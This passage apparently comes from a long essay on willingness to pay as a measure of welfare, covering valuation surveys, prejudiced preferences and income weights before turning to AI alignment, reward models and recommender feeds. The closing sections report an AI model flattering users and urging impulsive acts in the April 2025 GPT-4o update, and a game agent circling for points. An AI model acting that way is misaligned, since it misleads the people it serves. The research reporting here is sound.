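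When agencies ask about one cause at a time, they can also overstate how much people would pay. Posner and Sunstein imagine a survey in which the average American would pay $5 a year to reduce some harm to fish in the Atlantic, a total benefit of over $1 billion a year. If surveys about 1,000 other regulations produced the same answer, the average American would apparently be willing to spend $5,000 a year on good causes through regulation alone. Few people could afford that, and if they saw the whole list, they might offer almost nothing for the fish.

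### What better surveys can do

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel of experts whether courts could rely on such surveys. The panel, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, reported in 1993 that a carefully conducted survey could produce estimates reliable enough for a court to start from. It recommended interviewing people in person, reminding them of their budgets and of other things they could buy, and checking that their answers varied with the size of the damage. It also recommended asking people to vote for or against a program at a stated cost rather than to name an amount.

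Economists followed much of this advice when they valued the damage from the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. They asked a national sample of households to vote on a one-time tax to prevent a similar spill. Some people read about a smaller set of injuries, including dead birds and oiled marshes. Others read about a larger set, which also included harm to dolphins, young sea turtles and deep-water corals. The researchers reported in 2017 that the average household would pay at least $136 to prevent the smaller set and $153 to prevent the larger one. Multiplying the second figure by the number of households gave a total of about $17.2 billion.

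The answers responded to the amount of damage more believably than in the bird survey, but the increase was only $17, or about an eighth, and nobody knows how large it should have been. The survey's careful design reduced misunderstanding and reminded people of the cost, but it could not show whether a person who voted for the tax expected to be $153 worse off after another spill or thought the country had a duty to prevent one. The survey is therefore better evidence that Americans would support paying for prevention than that they lost $17.2 billion in welfare.

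### Refusals and exaggerations

Some people refuse to put a price on nature, or say zero because they think the polluter should pay. Analysts call these protest answers. Suppose that six people out of ten say $50, two say $0 because they don't care, and two say $0 in protest. The average is $30 if the analyst counts everyone and $37.50 if she drops the protesters. Neither average reflects the protesters' view that the question is the wrong one. Holland reported that analysts usually discarded such answers, along with impossibly high ones, as noise. He suggested trying to find out what people meant by them.

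People can also misstate a preference to influence the result. Someone who would pay $10 might say $500 if she wants the government to act and doesn't expect a bill. If she expects to pay whatever she says, she might say $1 and hope others pay the rest. Sen noted that economists have proposed ways to prevent this, but that no general method is certain to work. The vote that the NOAA panel recommended removes part of the temptation, because someone who would pay $10 has no reason to vote for a $50 tax if she believes the government will collect it.

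### Answers that show which side someone is on

Answers to political surveys are also open to doubt, because people may use them to support their party. In experiments published in 2015, the political scientist John Bullock and his colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that tend to divide the parties, such as whether unemployment had risen under a particular president. Some participants received a small payment for each correct answer. The gap between the parties was about 60 per cent smaller among them than among unpaid participants. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap was about 80 per cent smaller.

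Many of the unpaid participants had apparently been cheering for their side without being sure of the facts. Some may have known the right answer and others may have been guessing, since offering money for "don't know" closed more of the gap. The result gives us reason to distrust what people say about politics when a wrong answer has no consequences for them. It is harder to apply to preferences. Researchers can pay for a correct answer about unemployment, but they have no correct answer to check against when they ask how much someone values a coastline. They can only make the choice real and see what people give up.

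In experiments published in 2018, Christopher McConnell and colleagues tested whether people's political preferences affect their economic choices. Freelance editors in an online labor market asked for about 6.5 per cent less pay when the employer shared their politics. Shoppers were almost twice as likely to buy a discounted gift card from a seller who supported their party. In a survey with real payments, about three quarters of the participants turned down a larger sum when taking it would have sent money to the opposing party.

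People who give up money for partisan reasons are doing more than voicing support, so at least some partisan preferences are real. But the editors' discount could have several causes. An editor might enjoy working for someone who agrees with him, expect such an employer to treat him better, or want to help the cause. The first two reasons concern his own welfare, and the third may not. The people who refused the larger payment give clearer evidence of commitment, since they accepted a guaranteed loss to keep money from a party they opposed. An analyst who treated their refusal as a measure of welfare would have to conclude that they were better off with less money, but many of them may have refused because they thought taking it was wrong.

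## Whether a cost-benefit procedure can safely discount willingness to pay

An analyst who doesn't want to judge people's motives can count everything they would pay, treating a bigot's dollar the same as anyone else's. Nobody can then accuse her of replacing their values with her own, but she has to accept the result, whatever it is.

### Six trillion dollars against six hundred billion

Caplan, in *Are Grotesque Hypotheticals Cheap Shots?*, repeats two deliberately extreme cases that he had used in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In one, six trillion Nazis would each pay $1 for the Holocaust to happen, and six million Jews would each pay $100,000 to prevent it. The net benefit is

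6 trillion × $1 − 6 million × $100,000 = $6 trillion − $0.6 trillion = $5.4 trillion

so a rule that ranks outcomes by this total favors the genocide. In the other case, the only people in the world are a slave trader, the 10,000 penniless orphans he owns, and a millionaire cannibal called Hannibal. The orphans have nothing to bid, so the total is highest if Hannibal buys them all and eats them. By Caplan's account, Hanson accepted both results and objected mainly that the cases had little to do with real policy analysis.

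Caplan replied that philosophers use strange cases the way scientists use controlled experiments. He quoted the philosopher Michael Huemer, who pointed out that a theory is false if it implies that an act would be right in a situation where it would plainly be wrong, even if that situation never arises.

This refutes the claim that the highest total is always right. It doesn't show that a highway department should stop calculating totals, because a rule that fails when there are six trillion fanatics may still work well for guard rails. Caplan also conceded, in *Haunted By the Hitler Hypothetical*, that all consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, endorse monstrous acts in some imaginary case. But not every consequentialist would count the orphans' lives for nothing because they have no money.

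One could object that Caplan asked the victims the wrong question. The Kaldor-Hicks test depends on how much compensation losers would need, and hardly anyone would agree to be murdered for money. If the victims would refuse any sum, no number of $1 bids can outweigh their loss. This objection assumes that people start with a right to their own lives. The orphans don't have that right in Caplan's story, so an analyst who takes the story's property rights as given would ask the trader what he would accept.

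The answer is also weaker when many people share a danger, because most of us accept small risks of death in return for money or convenience. If six billion people each faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed, many of them might accept the risk for a price that a large enough group of bidders could pay.

### An adviser who does not judge

Hanson described himself as "merely serving as an advisor to help people get what they want". In *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy*, he calls this approach dealism. People who have to decide something together want different things, and each will listen to advice only if it seems likely to get them more of what they want. An adviser can help all of them by identifying options close to the Pareto frontier, the outcomes where nobody can get more without somebody else getting less. In the example of the closed street, a dealist would suggest that Ana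 and Ben pay Carla enough to make all three better off. The dealist would claim only that all three had reason to agree to this, not that it was morally good.

Dealism gives the adviser no reason to recommend the genocide, because the victims would get much less of what they want and so would not agree to the deal. Hanson also says that choosing one point on the frontier over another remains a zero-sum contest. Picking the outcome with the largest dollar total is one way to settle that contest, but dealism contains no argument for settling it that way. A consistent dealist could therefore reject Caplan's $5.4 trillion conclusion, but would have to stop treating the largest total as a recommendation.

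The orphans are a harder case for the adviser. If they take part in the negotiations, they will never agree to let Hannibal eat them. If they count only as property, the sale benefits both the trader and Hannibal, and the adviser has no grounds to object. He can't say which deals are available without a view about who takes part and who owns what, and that view will be partly moral.

Caplan made a different complaint in *The Deal Delusion*, that people often have better ways to get what they want than making deals, including persuasion, trickery and bullying. The Pope would baffle Catholics if he tried to bargain with them over abortion, but millions listen when he tells them it is wrong. Caplan suspected that Hanson's real reasons for favoring deals were moral: Hanson thought people ought to keep their agreements and not fight anyone who offers them a reasonable deal. This seems right about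 any dealist who wants the strong to bargain with weak people they could simply bully.

Hanson makes a better argument in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a reply to Tyler Cowen. Cowen had written that people's preferences are often confused or spiteful, and that values such as justice matter too. Hanson answered that a person's moral choices, if consistent, also reveal preferences. When we argue about what to do, none of us says our own moral preferences are too confused to deserve consideration, or asks an analyst to replace them with his.

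This is a good reason to be wary of officials who discount what other people want. But the fact that nobody likes being overruled doesn't show that nobody should be. The judge was right to overrule the bicycle thief, even though the thief didn't want it. A public agency also does more than advise people who are free to reject a deal. It decides whether to build the road, and the people who lose have to live with the result, so its officials are responsible for what they count.

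### A bottle of water in the desert

Willingness to pay can be misleading even when everyone is decent and well informed. In *Efficiency*, the economist Steve Landsburg imagined Bill Gates walking through a desert with a bottle of water and passing a man called Fred who is half dead of thirst. Gates values the water at $10,000 because he is so rich that the sum means little to him. Fred would pay $100, which is all he has. Under the simplest version of the efficiency criterion, Gates keeps the water because he values it at a higher dollar amount.

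Now suppose that Fred snatches the bottle and won't sell it for less than $50,000. That is more than $10,000, so under the criterion he should keep it. If Gates snatches it back, Gates should keep it. Landsburg admitted that the criterion "flirts with incoherence" here. The problem comes from the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, which also decided the result for Carla's shop.

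Landsburg thought the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept rarely matters, because it is large only when the stakes are large compared with a person's income. Suppose a guard rail costs $10 million and will save one life among a million people. The average person pays $10 and gets a one-in-a-million chance of being the person it saves. The rail is a good investment if that chance is worth $15 to people and an extravagance if it is worth $5. Landsburg said he could prove that the two measures are nearly equal for stakes this small, provided people have stable preferences.

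People may not meet that condition. For *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare* (2007), Sunstein asked about 35 Harvard law students what they would pay each year to reduce their annual risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water from one in 500,000 to one in 600,000. The median answer was $50. He asked the same number of students how much they would need to be paid to accept the opposite change, and the median was $100, twice as much for a difference in risk of only one in three million. A multiple-choice question to a few dozen law students is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agency can't assume the two amounts will match just because the stakes are small.

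Poverty doesn't always justify ignoring a low willingness to pay. Suppose a regulation would make water safer at a cost of $50 per resident, but poor residents would pay at most $20 each for it. If the water company passes the full cost on to them, the regulation makes them buy something they value less than the money. Sunstein argued that forcing this purchase doesn't help poor people, and that the remedy for poverty is to give them more resources. But if the residents pay only $5 each and other people pay the remaining $45, each resident gains $15. The regulation still fails a cost-benefit test by $30 per resident, although it may increase welfare if a dollar matters more to the residents than to the others.

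The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its official guidance on appraising public spending, includes a formula for this kind of adjustment. An analyst multiplies each group's gains and losses by

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

where both incomes take household size into account. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If the residents in the water example have half the median income, their weight is about 2.46. If the others have twice the median income, theirs is about 0.41. The weighted result is 2.46 × $15 − 0.41 × $45, or a gain of about $19. But if the others have the median income, their weight is 1, and the result is a loss of about $8. The analyst therefore needs to know who will really bear the cost.

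This adjustment is open to dispute, but it is easy to check. Anyone can see the formula and look up the incomes, and officials don't have to decide why a person wants safer water.

### Which payments to correct

Adler and Posner wanted agencies to correct willingness to pay more systematically. They observed in 2000 that agencies already recognized the problems but dealt with them in an ad hoc way. Their proposed corrections differ according to the problem, and so does the information an agency would need:

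| Problem | Correction | What the agency has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed preferences | Estimate the informed preference | What people would pay if they knew the facts |
| Adaptive preferences | Estimate the preference without the adaptation | What people would want if they had had better options |
| Disinterested preferences | Leave them out | How much of a payment is for the person's own benefit |
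| Objectively bad preferences | Discount them | Which things are bad for people |
| Unequal wealth | Treat people differently according to wealth | People's incomes, and how much more a dollar is worth to the poor |

The corrections in the table are not equally reliable, even if there is an equally good reason for each. An agency can often explain a fact to people and ask them again, but it can't use this method to find out what Jayamma would have wanted if the kiln had offered her a better job thirty years earlier.

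Malicious preferences are hard to fit into this scheme, because a prejudiced man's preference isn't distorted if he really is better off when the people he dislikes stay away. An agency that ignores his willingness to pay then needs a moral reason other than maximizing overall welfare. Sunstein wrote in 2007 that he believed malicious preferences should not count but would not try to defend that belief.

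Acland (2021), in *What's in, what's out?*, proposes a rule that depends less on a theory of welfare. The usual definition requires analysts to include any impact that people would pay for. Acland points out that analysts leave out impacts on rights and on the distribution of income, though people would pay for those too. He would include only impacts over which consumers should be sovereign, since an analyst who uses willingness to pay treats the consumer's own judgment as final.

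Under Acland's rule, an analyst can look at the kind of impact instead of each person's motives. You can decide how much a quiet street is worth to you, but not which ethnic groups may live there, whether you want to exclude them out of hatred or because you sincerely believe they would be happier elsewhere. But somebody still has to decide which impacts consumers should be sovereign over. Almost everyone would include street noise and exclude racial segregation, while people who care about a distant forest disagree about whether to include it.

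Sunstein treats his rule about respecting people's informed choices for themselves as a rebuttable presumption. An official who wants to override a choice has to show what is wrong with it. Sunstein hoped that people with different theories of welfare could agree on this rule. The rule protects a bus passenger from an official who thinks she would be better off walking. It gives much less protection to a resident who wants to keep the bus out of his neighborhood, because he is also choosing for the passenger.

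### An invented bus line

To see how much these corrections can matter, suppose a council is considering a $200,000 bus line. A thousand people would use the line and each pay $300 to have it. Four thousand residents along the route would each pay $50 to stop it. Of each $50, $15 is to avoid the noise, $10 comes from a false belief that buses bring crime, $20 comes from dislike of the people who would ride, and $5 is to spite the mayor, who proposed the line.

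| What the council counts | Value of residents' objections | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| Everything except the dislike | $120,000 | −$20,000 |
| Noise and spite only | $80,000 | +$20,000 |
| Noise only | $60,000 | +$40,000 |

The case for the line depends on both a factual correction and a moral one, because neither alone makes the total positive. If the council corrects only the false belief, because it trusts itself only on matters of fact, the total is −$60,000. If it leaves out the dislike and the spite but keeps the false belief, the total is zero.

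The false belief is the easiest to deal with. The council can compare crime along similar bus routes before and after they opened, publish the figures and ask the residents again. Those who believe the figures will lower their own bids. Others may remain frightened. Their fear is unpleasant even if it has no basis, but it may fade once the buses are running.

Like the landlord's dislike of his tenants, this dislike may persist even after the person learns all the facts. To exclude that $20, the council must hold that a wish to keep certain people away gives it no reason to deny them a bus.

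### When the analyst misreads the objection

Now suppose the analyst has misunderstood some of the residents. They complained about "those people at the stop at midnight", and she took this for prejudice, but $15 of the $20 she classed as dislike was about being kept awake. The true cost of the noise is then $30 per resident, or $120,000 altogether, and the bus line has a net benefit of −$20,000, but the analyst still reports +$40,000. The council builds a line that does more harm than good, and the residents it keeps awake learn that the council considers them prejudiced.

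She could also make the opposite mistake. If the residents dislike the riders but describe the whole $20 as a complaint about noise, she will count $35 per resident after removing the false belief and any spite she can identify. She will then report a net benefit of −$40,000, and the council will reject a line whose true net benefit is $40,000.

In this example, wrongly counting the $20 costs more than wrongly excluding it. Let *p* be the probability that all $20 is dislike, and suppose that otherwise $15 of it is about noise. The expected net benefit of building the line is

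$40,000 × *p* − $20,000 × (1 − *p*)

which is positive if *p* is greater than one third. A council that thought the residents were as likely to be prejudiced as not should therefore build. Acland also concludes that it costs more to include impacts that don't belong in the analysis than to exclude impacts that do. That could easily be wrong in a particular case, since a louder bus or fewer riders would change the figures here.

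The calculation also assumes that the analyst has a reliable estimate of *p*, which will be hard to get. Residents may not know how much of their irritation is about noise. The experiments in which people paid to destroy each other's money showed that envy is hard to distinguish from a sense of fairness, even in a laboratory.

Once residents learn that the council counts noise and ignores dislike, they have a reason to talk about noise. The council will count the full $50 for those who understand the rules and discount only those who are frank about their motives. Supporters of the bus line, meanwhile, have an incentive to call every complaint prejudice.

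The council can avoid part of this problem by valuing the noise itself without asking anyone why they object. The UK guidance describes how analysts estimate the value of green space by comparing the prices of houses near it with those of other houses. The council could use the same method for noise, but houses beside bus stops may be cheaper partly because buyers dislike bus riders, which would bring the prejudice back into the estimate. Streets where delivery vans make a similar amount of noise would be a better comparison. The method works only for impacts that affect market prices, so it wouldn't help with a forest that nobody visits.

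### Who decides what to discount

Sunstein mentions in a footnote that the case for respecting people's choices could be stronger if the officials who want to interfere are self-interested or malevolent, but he sets the point aside. An agency that routinely discounts willingness to pay has to address that possibility.

Using the same survey, an official who wants the bus line could classify all $50 as error or ill will and report a net benefit of $100,000, while one who opposes it could count everything and report a net loss of $100,000. Their reports would differ by $200,000, the entire cost of the line, without either official falsifying an answer.

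Discretionary corrections to willingness to pay are awkward for Adler and Posner, who defend cost-benefit analysis partly as a way to constrain agencies that might otherwise evaluate projects improperly. Each correction loosens that constraint. A review of their later book in Issues in Science and Technology says they also value the method because it encourages transparency and accountability. They can answer that agencies already make such corrections, and that it is better to make them openly and consistently. This is persuasive as long as the agency also publishes the uncorrected figures, so that critics can see what it removed.

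Courts can also limit what officials do. Posner and Sunstein argue that an American agency that ignores the welfare losses of people with moral commitments may be acting arbitrarily, and so violating the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. But a judge reviewing the agency's reasons is no better placed than the analyst to know why a resident said $50.

Case-by-case discounting is probably least reliable where prejudice is most common. If the four thousand residents elect the council, its officials will be reluctant to call them prejudiced and may find it easier to dismiss the riders' complaints as resentment. Those who most need protection from the residents' preferences would then depend on officials the residents elected.

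### Rules made in advance

The council could instead adopt a general rule never to count objections to the kind of people who use a public service, and do so before it knows which projects the rule will affect. This still requires a moral judgment, but officials can't adjust it to help a project they like. Residents could disguise their dislike as a concern about noise, so the council would still need its own estimate of the noise.

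Rights go further and rule out some decisions whatever the cost-benefit total. Nobody needs to ask six million people what they would pay to stay alive before deciding that a government may not kill them. For harms this grave, a right is much safer than discounting some willingness to pay, because it doesn't depend on anyone judging people's motives accurately. But rights can't settle most of a council's decisions. For example, people may have a right not to be excluded from buses because of their race without having a right to a bus on every street.

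American courts have sometimes refused to let officials consider other people's prejudice, even when it could do real damage. *Palmore v. Sidoti: The Troubling Effects of “Private Biases”* recounts the best-known example. Linda Sidoti Palmore, a white woman in Florida, had custody of her young daughter Melanie and married a Black man, Charles Palmore. Melanie's father asked a court for custody. The court agreed because of the "social stigmatization" it expected Melanie to suffer, and a Florida appeals court affirmed.

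The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in 1984. The justices held that the effects of racial prejudice, "however real", could not justify taking Melanie from her mother, and that the law could not give effect to private biases, "directly or indirectly". They did not deny that a child in Melanie's position might face extra pressures.

The trial court said that the father's resentment of his former wife's choice of partner was not a sufficient reason to take Melanie away from her. Prejudice affected the decision only through a prediction about the child's welfare, which may have been accurate. A court that tried only to maximize welfare would have had to weigh the stigma against everything else in Melanie's life.

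The Supreme Court's rule therefore requires judges to ignore harm that a child might really suffer, but it prevents hostile neighbors from breaking up a family by being cruel enough to its children. It also limits what judges can do in the name of a child's welfare, which mattered here because two Florida courts had given effect to prejudice on that ground.

*Palmore* would not settle the bus case, because it concerned a racial classification by the government, while the residents might dislike the riders for being poor or students. A legal bar covers only the prejudices that lawmakers or judges have already agreed to exclude, and they may take a long time to agree.

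An agency can fairly safely correct an error of fact if it checks the facts and publishes its evidence, and it can adjust for income if it applies the same formula to everyone. It is much riskier to let the agency decide, one project at a time, which people have bad motives. General rules and rights, enforced by somebody other than the project's sponsor, are a better way to exclude prejudice.

### What governments tell their analysts

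The UK government's current guidance, the February 2026 edition of the *Green Book*, allows for several of these problems without asking analysts to judge each person's motives. Analysts start from market prices, but may depart from them when, for example, a product is worse for people than they realize. As in the United States, analysts should use stated preferences only when they lack robust evidence from people's behavior.

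Analysts can also use wellbeing valuation. They ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, estimate statistically how much different circumstances affect the answers, and convert those effects into money. This avoids relying on people's predictions about what will make them happy. But in the bus example, it would still count the residents' prejudice. If they are less satisfied because they dislike the riders, the survey will record a real fall in satisfaction, and the bus line will look worse.

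The government addresses unequal wealth more explicitly, requiring analysts who use the income weights to show the unweighted figures beside the weighted ones. Public bodies must have due regard to advancing equality for groups that the Equality Act 2010 protects, so the analysis should show how a project affects them. The government also warns against rejecting a project simply because its measured benefits are smaller than its costs, since it may have important benefits that analysts can't express in money. British officials could therefore approve a bus line with a negative total, perhaps because it would let disabled people reach a hospital, without first deciding which residents were prejudiced.

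American guidance has changed more abruptly. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version of Circular A-4, with its distributional analysis, took effect for proposed regulations on March 1, 2024, and the Office of Management and Budget rescinded it in February 2025. In *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025), an analyst of federal regulation recalls having criticized parts of the 2023 text as internally inconsistent. A companion document, Circular A-94, had a similar revision in 2023, and Robinson noted in 2025 that the government had not yet rescinded it. The weight given to a poor person's loss can therefore depend on who is in office and which circular applies.

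For the option they recommend, British analysts must also work out switching values, which show how far an important assumption would have to change before the option stopped being worth the money. This requirement would be useful in either country. In the bus example, the riders' benefits exceed the cost of the line by $100,000, or $25 for each of the four thousand residents. The line is worth building as long as the residents' legitimate objections are worth less than $25 per person on average.

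The council then doesn't need to decide exactly how much of each resident's $50 comes from dislike or spite. It can publish the total that counts everything, −$100,000, beside the total that counts only noise, +$40,000, and explain that the decision depends on whether the legitimate objections exceed $25 per resident. A resident who thinks the council has underestimated the noise can challenge that estimate without having to prove he isn't prejudiced.

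## Which of a user's wishes an AI system should serve

An AI system usually has a few seconds to answer a person's request, and it often has to guess which of that person's wishes matters. Suppose Leila has quarrelled with her sister over a loan and asks an AI assistant to write a message telling her sister that she never wants to speak to her again. The assistant could write it, write something milder, ask what happened, or suggest that she wait until morning.

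### Six things a system could follow

AI researchers use "alignment" for the task of making a system act in line with what people want or value. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, pointed out that people describe the goal in ways that sound alike but differ a great deal. He distinguished six things a system could follow, most of which resemble some account of welfare:

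| Option | What the assistant would go by | Nearest account of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Leila's words, taken literally | None |
| Intentions | What she meant by them | Actual preferences, judged from what she says |
| Revealed preferences | What her behavior suggests she prefers | Actual preferences, judged from what she does |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Informed preferences |
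| Interests | What is good for her, objectively speaking | Objective goods |
| Values | What it morally ought to do | None, since morality covers more than her welfare |

Hardly anyone wants a system that follows instructions literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly that. Gabriel gives a real case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained a program to maximize its score, and it went in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

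A system that follows intentions does better. Leila may mainly want her sister to understand how hurt she is, and a good assistant might offer a message explaining this. But people can intend things that are bad for them, as Ron did when he asked for drug B.

Revealed preferences are hard to interpret. If Leila wrote and deleted four such messages this week, she may want to make peace, or she may have disliked the wording. Any behavior fits many different goals, and a system can learn little from people's ordinary behavior about what they would want in a rare situation such as an emergency. Gabriel's other objections concern self-harming, malicious and adaptive preferences, which trouble economists too.

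An assistant can sometimes follow Leila's informed preferences without an ideal adviser's knowledge of what she would want under better conditions. Unlike a regulator, it is already talking to her, so it can help her become better informed and then ask what she wants. For example, if her sister may have repaid the loan yesterday, the assistant can suggest that Leila check her bank account and then ask whether she still wants the message. This doesn't help if she knows everything relevant and still wants something self-destructive.

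An assistant that followed her interests might try to save the relationship even then, reasoning that close relationships are good for people. Gabriel thinks this option has much to recommend it, since most people agree on the core of a good life, including health, security, autonomy and relationships. He is probably right about the list, but the assistant would have difficulty applying it to Leila. It has heard only her side of one quarrel, so it can't tell whether her sister is a loyal friend or has been stealing from her for years.

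Gabriel prefers the last option, partly because moral principles can combine the others. For example, under Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, a system could follow most of a user's wishes. This leaves open which principles to choose when people disagree. Even if they agreed on a principle like Mill's, it would still be unclear what a system should do about wishes that might harm only the user.

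### How a rating becomes a score

Developers can't simply type one of these options into a language model. They teach it much of its behavior through ratings. In a common method, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developers then fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer *a* a score *r*(*a*). They choose the scores so that, as nearly as possible,

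probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If two answers have the same score, the probability is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises it to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to about 88 per cent. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

Suppose that in quarrels like Leila's, raters choose the answer that takes the user's side 60 per cent of the time. The score fitted to those choices would be about 0.41 points higher for that answer than for the alternative. A system that always gave the higher-scoring answer would take the user's side every time, even though raters chose the other answer 40 per cent of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model, which weakens the effect, but a modest preference among raters can still become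 a strong tendency in the system.

Scores can also be a poor guide to the rater's own good, because a rating is a stated preference about an answer, and people usually give it before they know the results of following it. Ron might have given full marks to a confident answer recommending drug B. Many raters judge answers to requests that other people wrote, so they never live with the results. A user who rates her own conversation may be reporting how it made her feel. A hedonist would count that feeling, but only as a few minutes of pleasure to weigh against the loss of a sister.

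### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how ratings misled it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

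OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and gives each a weight. For this update it had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some invented scores show how this can happen, where *w* is the weight on users' feedback:

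| Answer | Main signal | Users' feedback | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

Raising the weight changes the top-ranked answer from the frank one to the flattering one, even though the answers and the users' opinions stay the same.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and it released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

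This account is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. It also thought users' stored memories might have made the flattery worse in some cases. Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim that the model's hidden instructions differed before and after the withdrawal, but this is weak evidence of another cause because OpenAI had changed those instructions to reduce the flattery. The episode is better evidence that a company can ask its users what they like, get a clear answer, and release something it soon regards as bad for them.

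### Flattery in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since tested what flattering answers do to people in Leila's position. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that across their comparisons the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

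The technology news site The Decoder repeats an example in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The study used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, according to the preprint of the same research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). This was a different version from the one OpenAI withdrew, and it had caused no such public outcry. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so the percentages may not describe current ones. For ordinary advice questions, the researchers counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected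 the user's action. A typical model gave such an answer to only 885 of the 3,027 questions.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, an increase of 25 per cent, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Participants in those also wrote to the other person, and 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering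 one.

People nevertheless preferred the flattery. In the live conversations, they rated the agreeable chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but did not noticeably reduce the reply's effect on their judgment.

The study's conclusions about flattery are limited because it had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They left out a neutral one partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore measure the difference between approval and disapproval, and the disapproval may account for some of it. In the imagined quarrels, a crowd had already judged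 the user to be wrong, so the disapproving reply was arguably accurate. In the live conversations, nobody had heard the other side, and some of the people who became more convinced they were right may have been correct. The researchers also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later lost a friend.

Even so, the experiments are a good reason not to treat a high rating as proof of benefit. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". If a user asks for an outside opinion and rates the answer highly because she doesn't realize it only echoes her own, her rating rests on a factual mistake. It is no better guide to her welfare than Ron's request for drug B. A person who knows she is being flattered and enjoys it is a harder case, and theories of welfare disagree about her as they do about the man who counts grass.

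### What people click on and what they ask for

Social media companies have usually relied on behavior more than ratings. Their programs predict which posts a user will share, reply to or linger over, and show those first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes this as serving revealed preferences and compares it with what users said they wanted.

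In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X. For each person, they collected the first ten posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants read the two sets mixed together in random order, and said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

| Measure | Difference in the engagement-based feed, in standard deviations |
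|---|---:|
| Anger that posts expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |

Judged by users' behavior, the program succeeded, since Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the site. But participants did not prefer the political posts it selected. The comparison with accounts they followed matters because, without it, the angry posts they saw could be explained entirely by their choice to follow angry people.

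Twitter has changed a good deal since then. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users. They connect the feed's poor match with users' values to tensions in what people engage with.

Companies that ask people what they want, instead of relying on clicks, may only replace one mistake with another. Clicks seem to give too much weight to whatever provokes people, and ratings too much to whatever agrees with them. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the posts that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the reader's existing opinions. Thumbs-up ratings from users also contributed to the flattery in ChatGPT.

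### When the system changes what the user wants

A system that someone uses every day can change the preferences by which she later judges it. For example, in January, before she starts using a video app, Noor might rate an evening with a novel at 8 and an evening of short videos at 4. By June she finds novels slow, and she rates the novel at 3 and the videos at 7. Her rating of the videos has risen even though they are no better.

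Whether this was bad for Noor depends on which of her preferences we use to judge it. An evening on the app leaves her 4 points worse off by her January preferences and 4 points better off by her June preferences. Parfit's rule was to judge each life by the preferences she would have in it, which makes reading slightly better, by 8 to 7. But if the app had eventually brought her up to a 9, it would have done her good by the same rule. Heathwood accepted a similar conclusion about the billionaire's pill. An objectivist could reply that Noor, like Maya, has lost something valuable.

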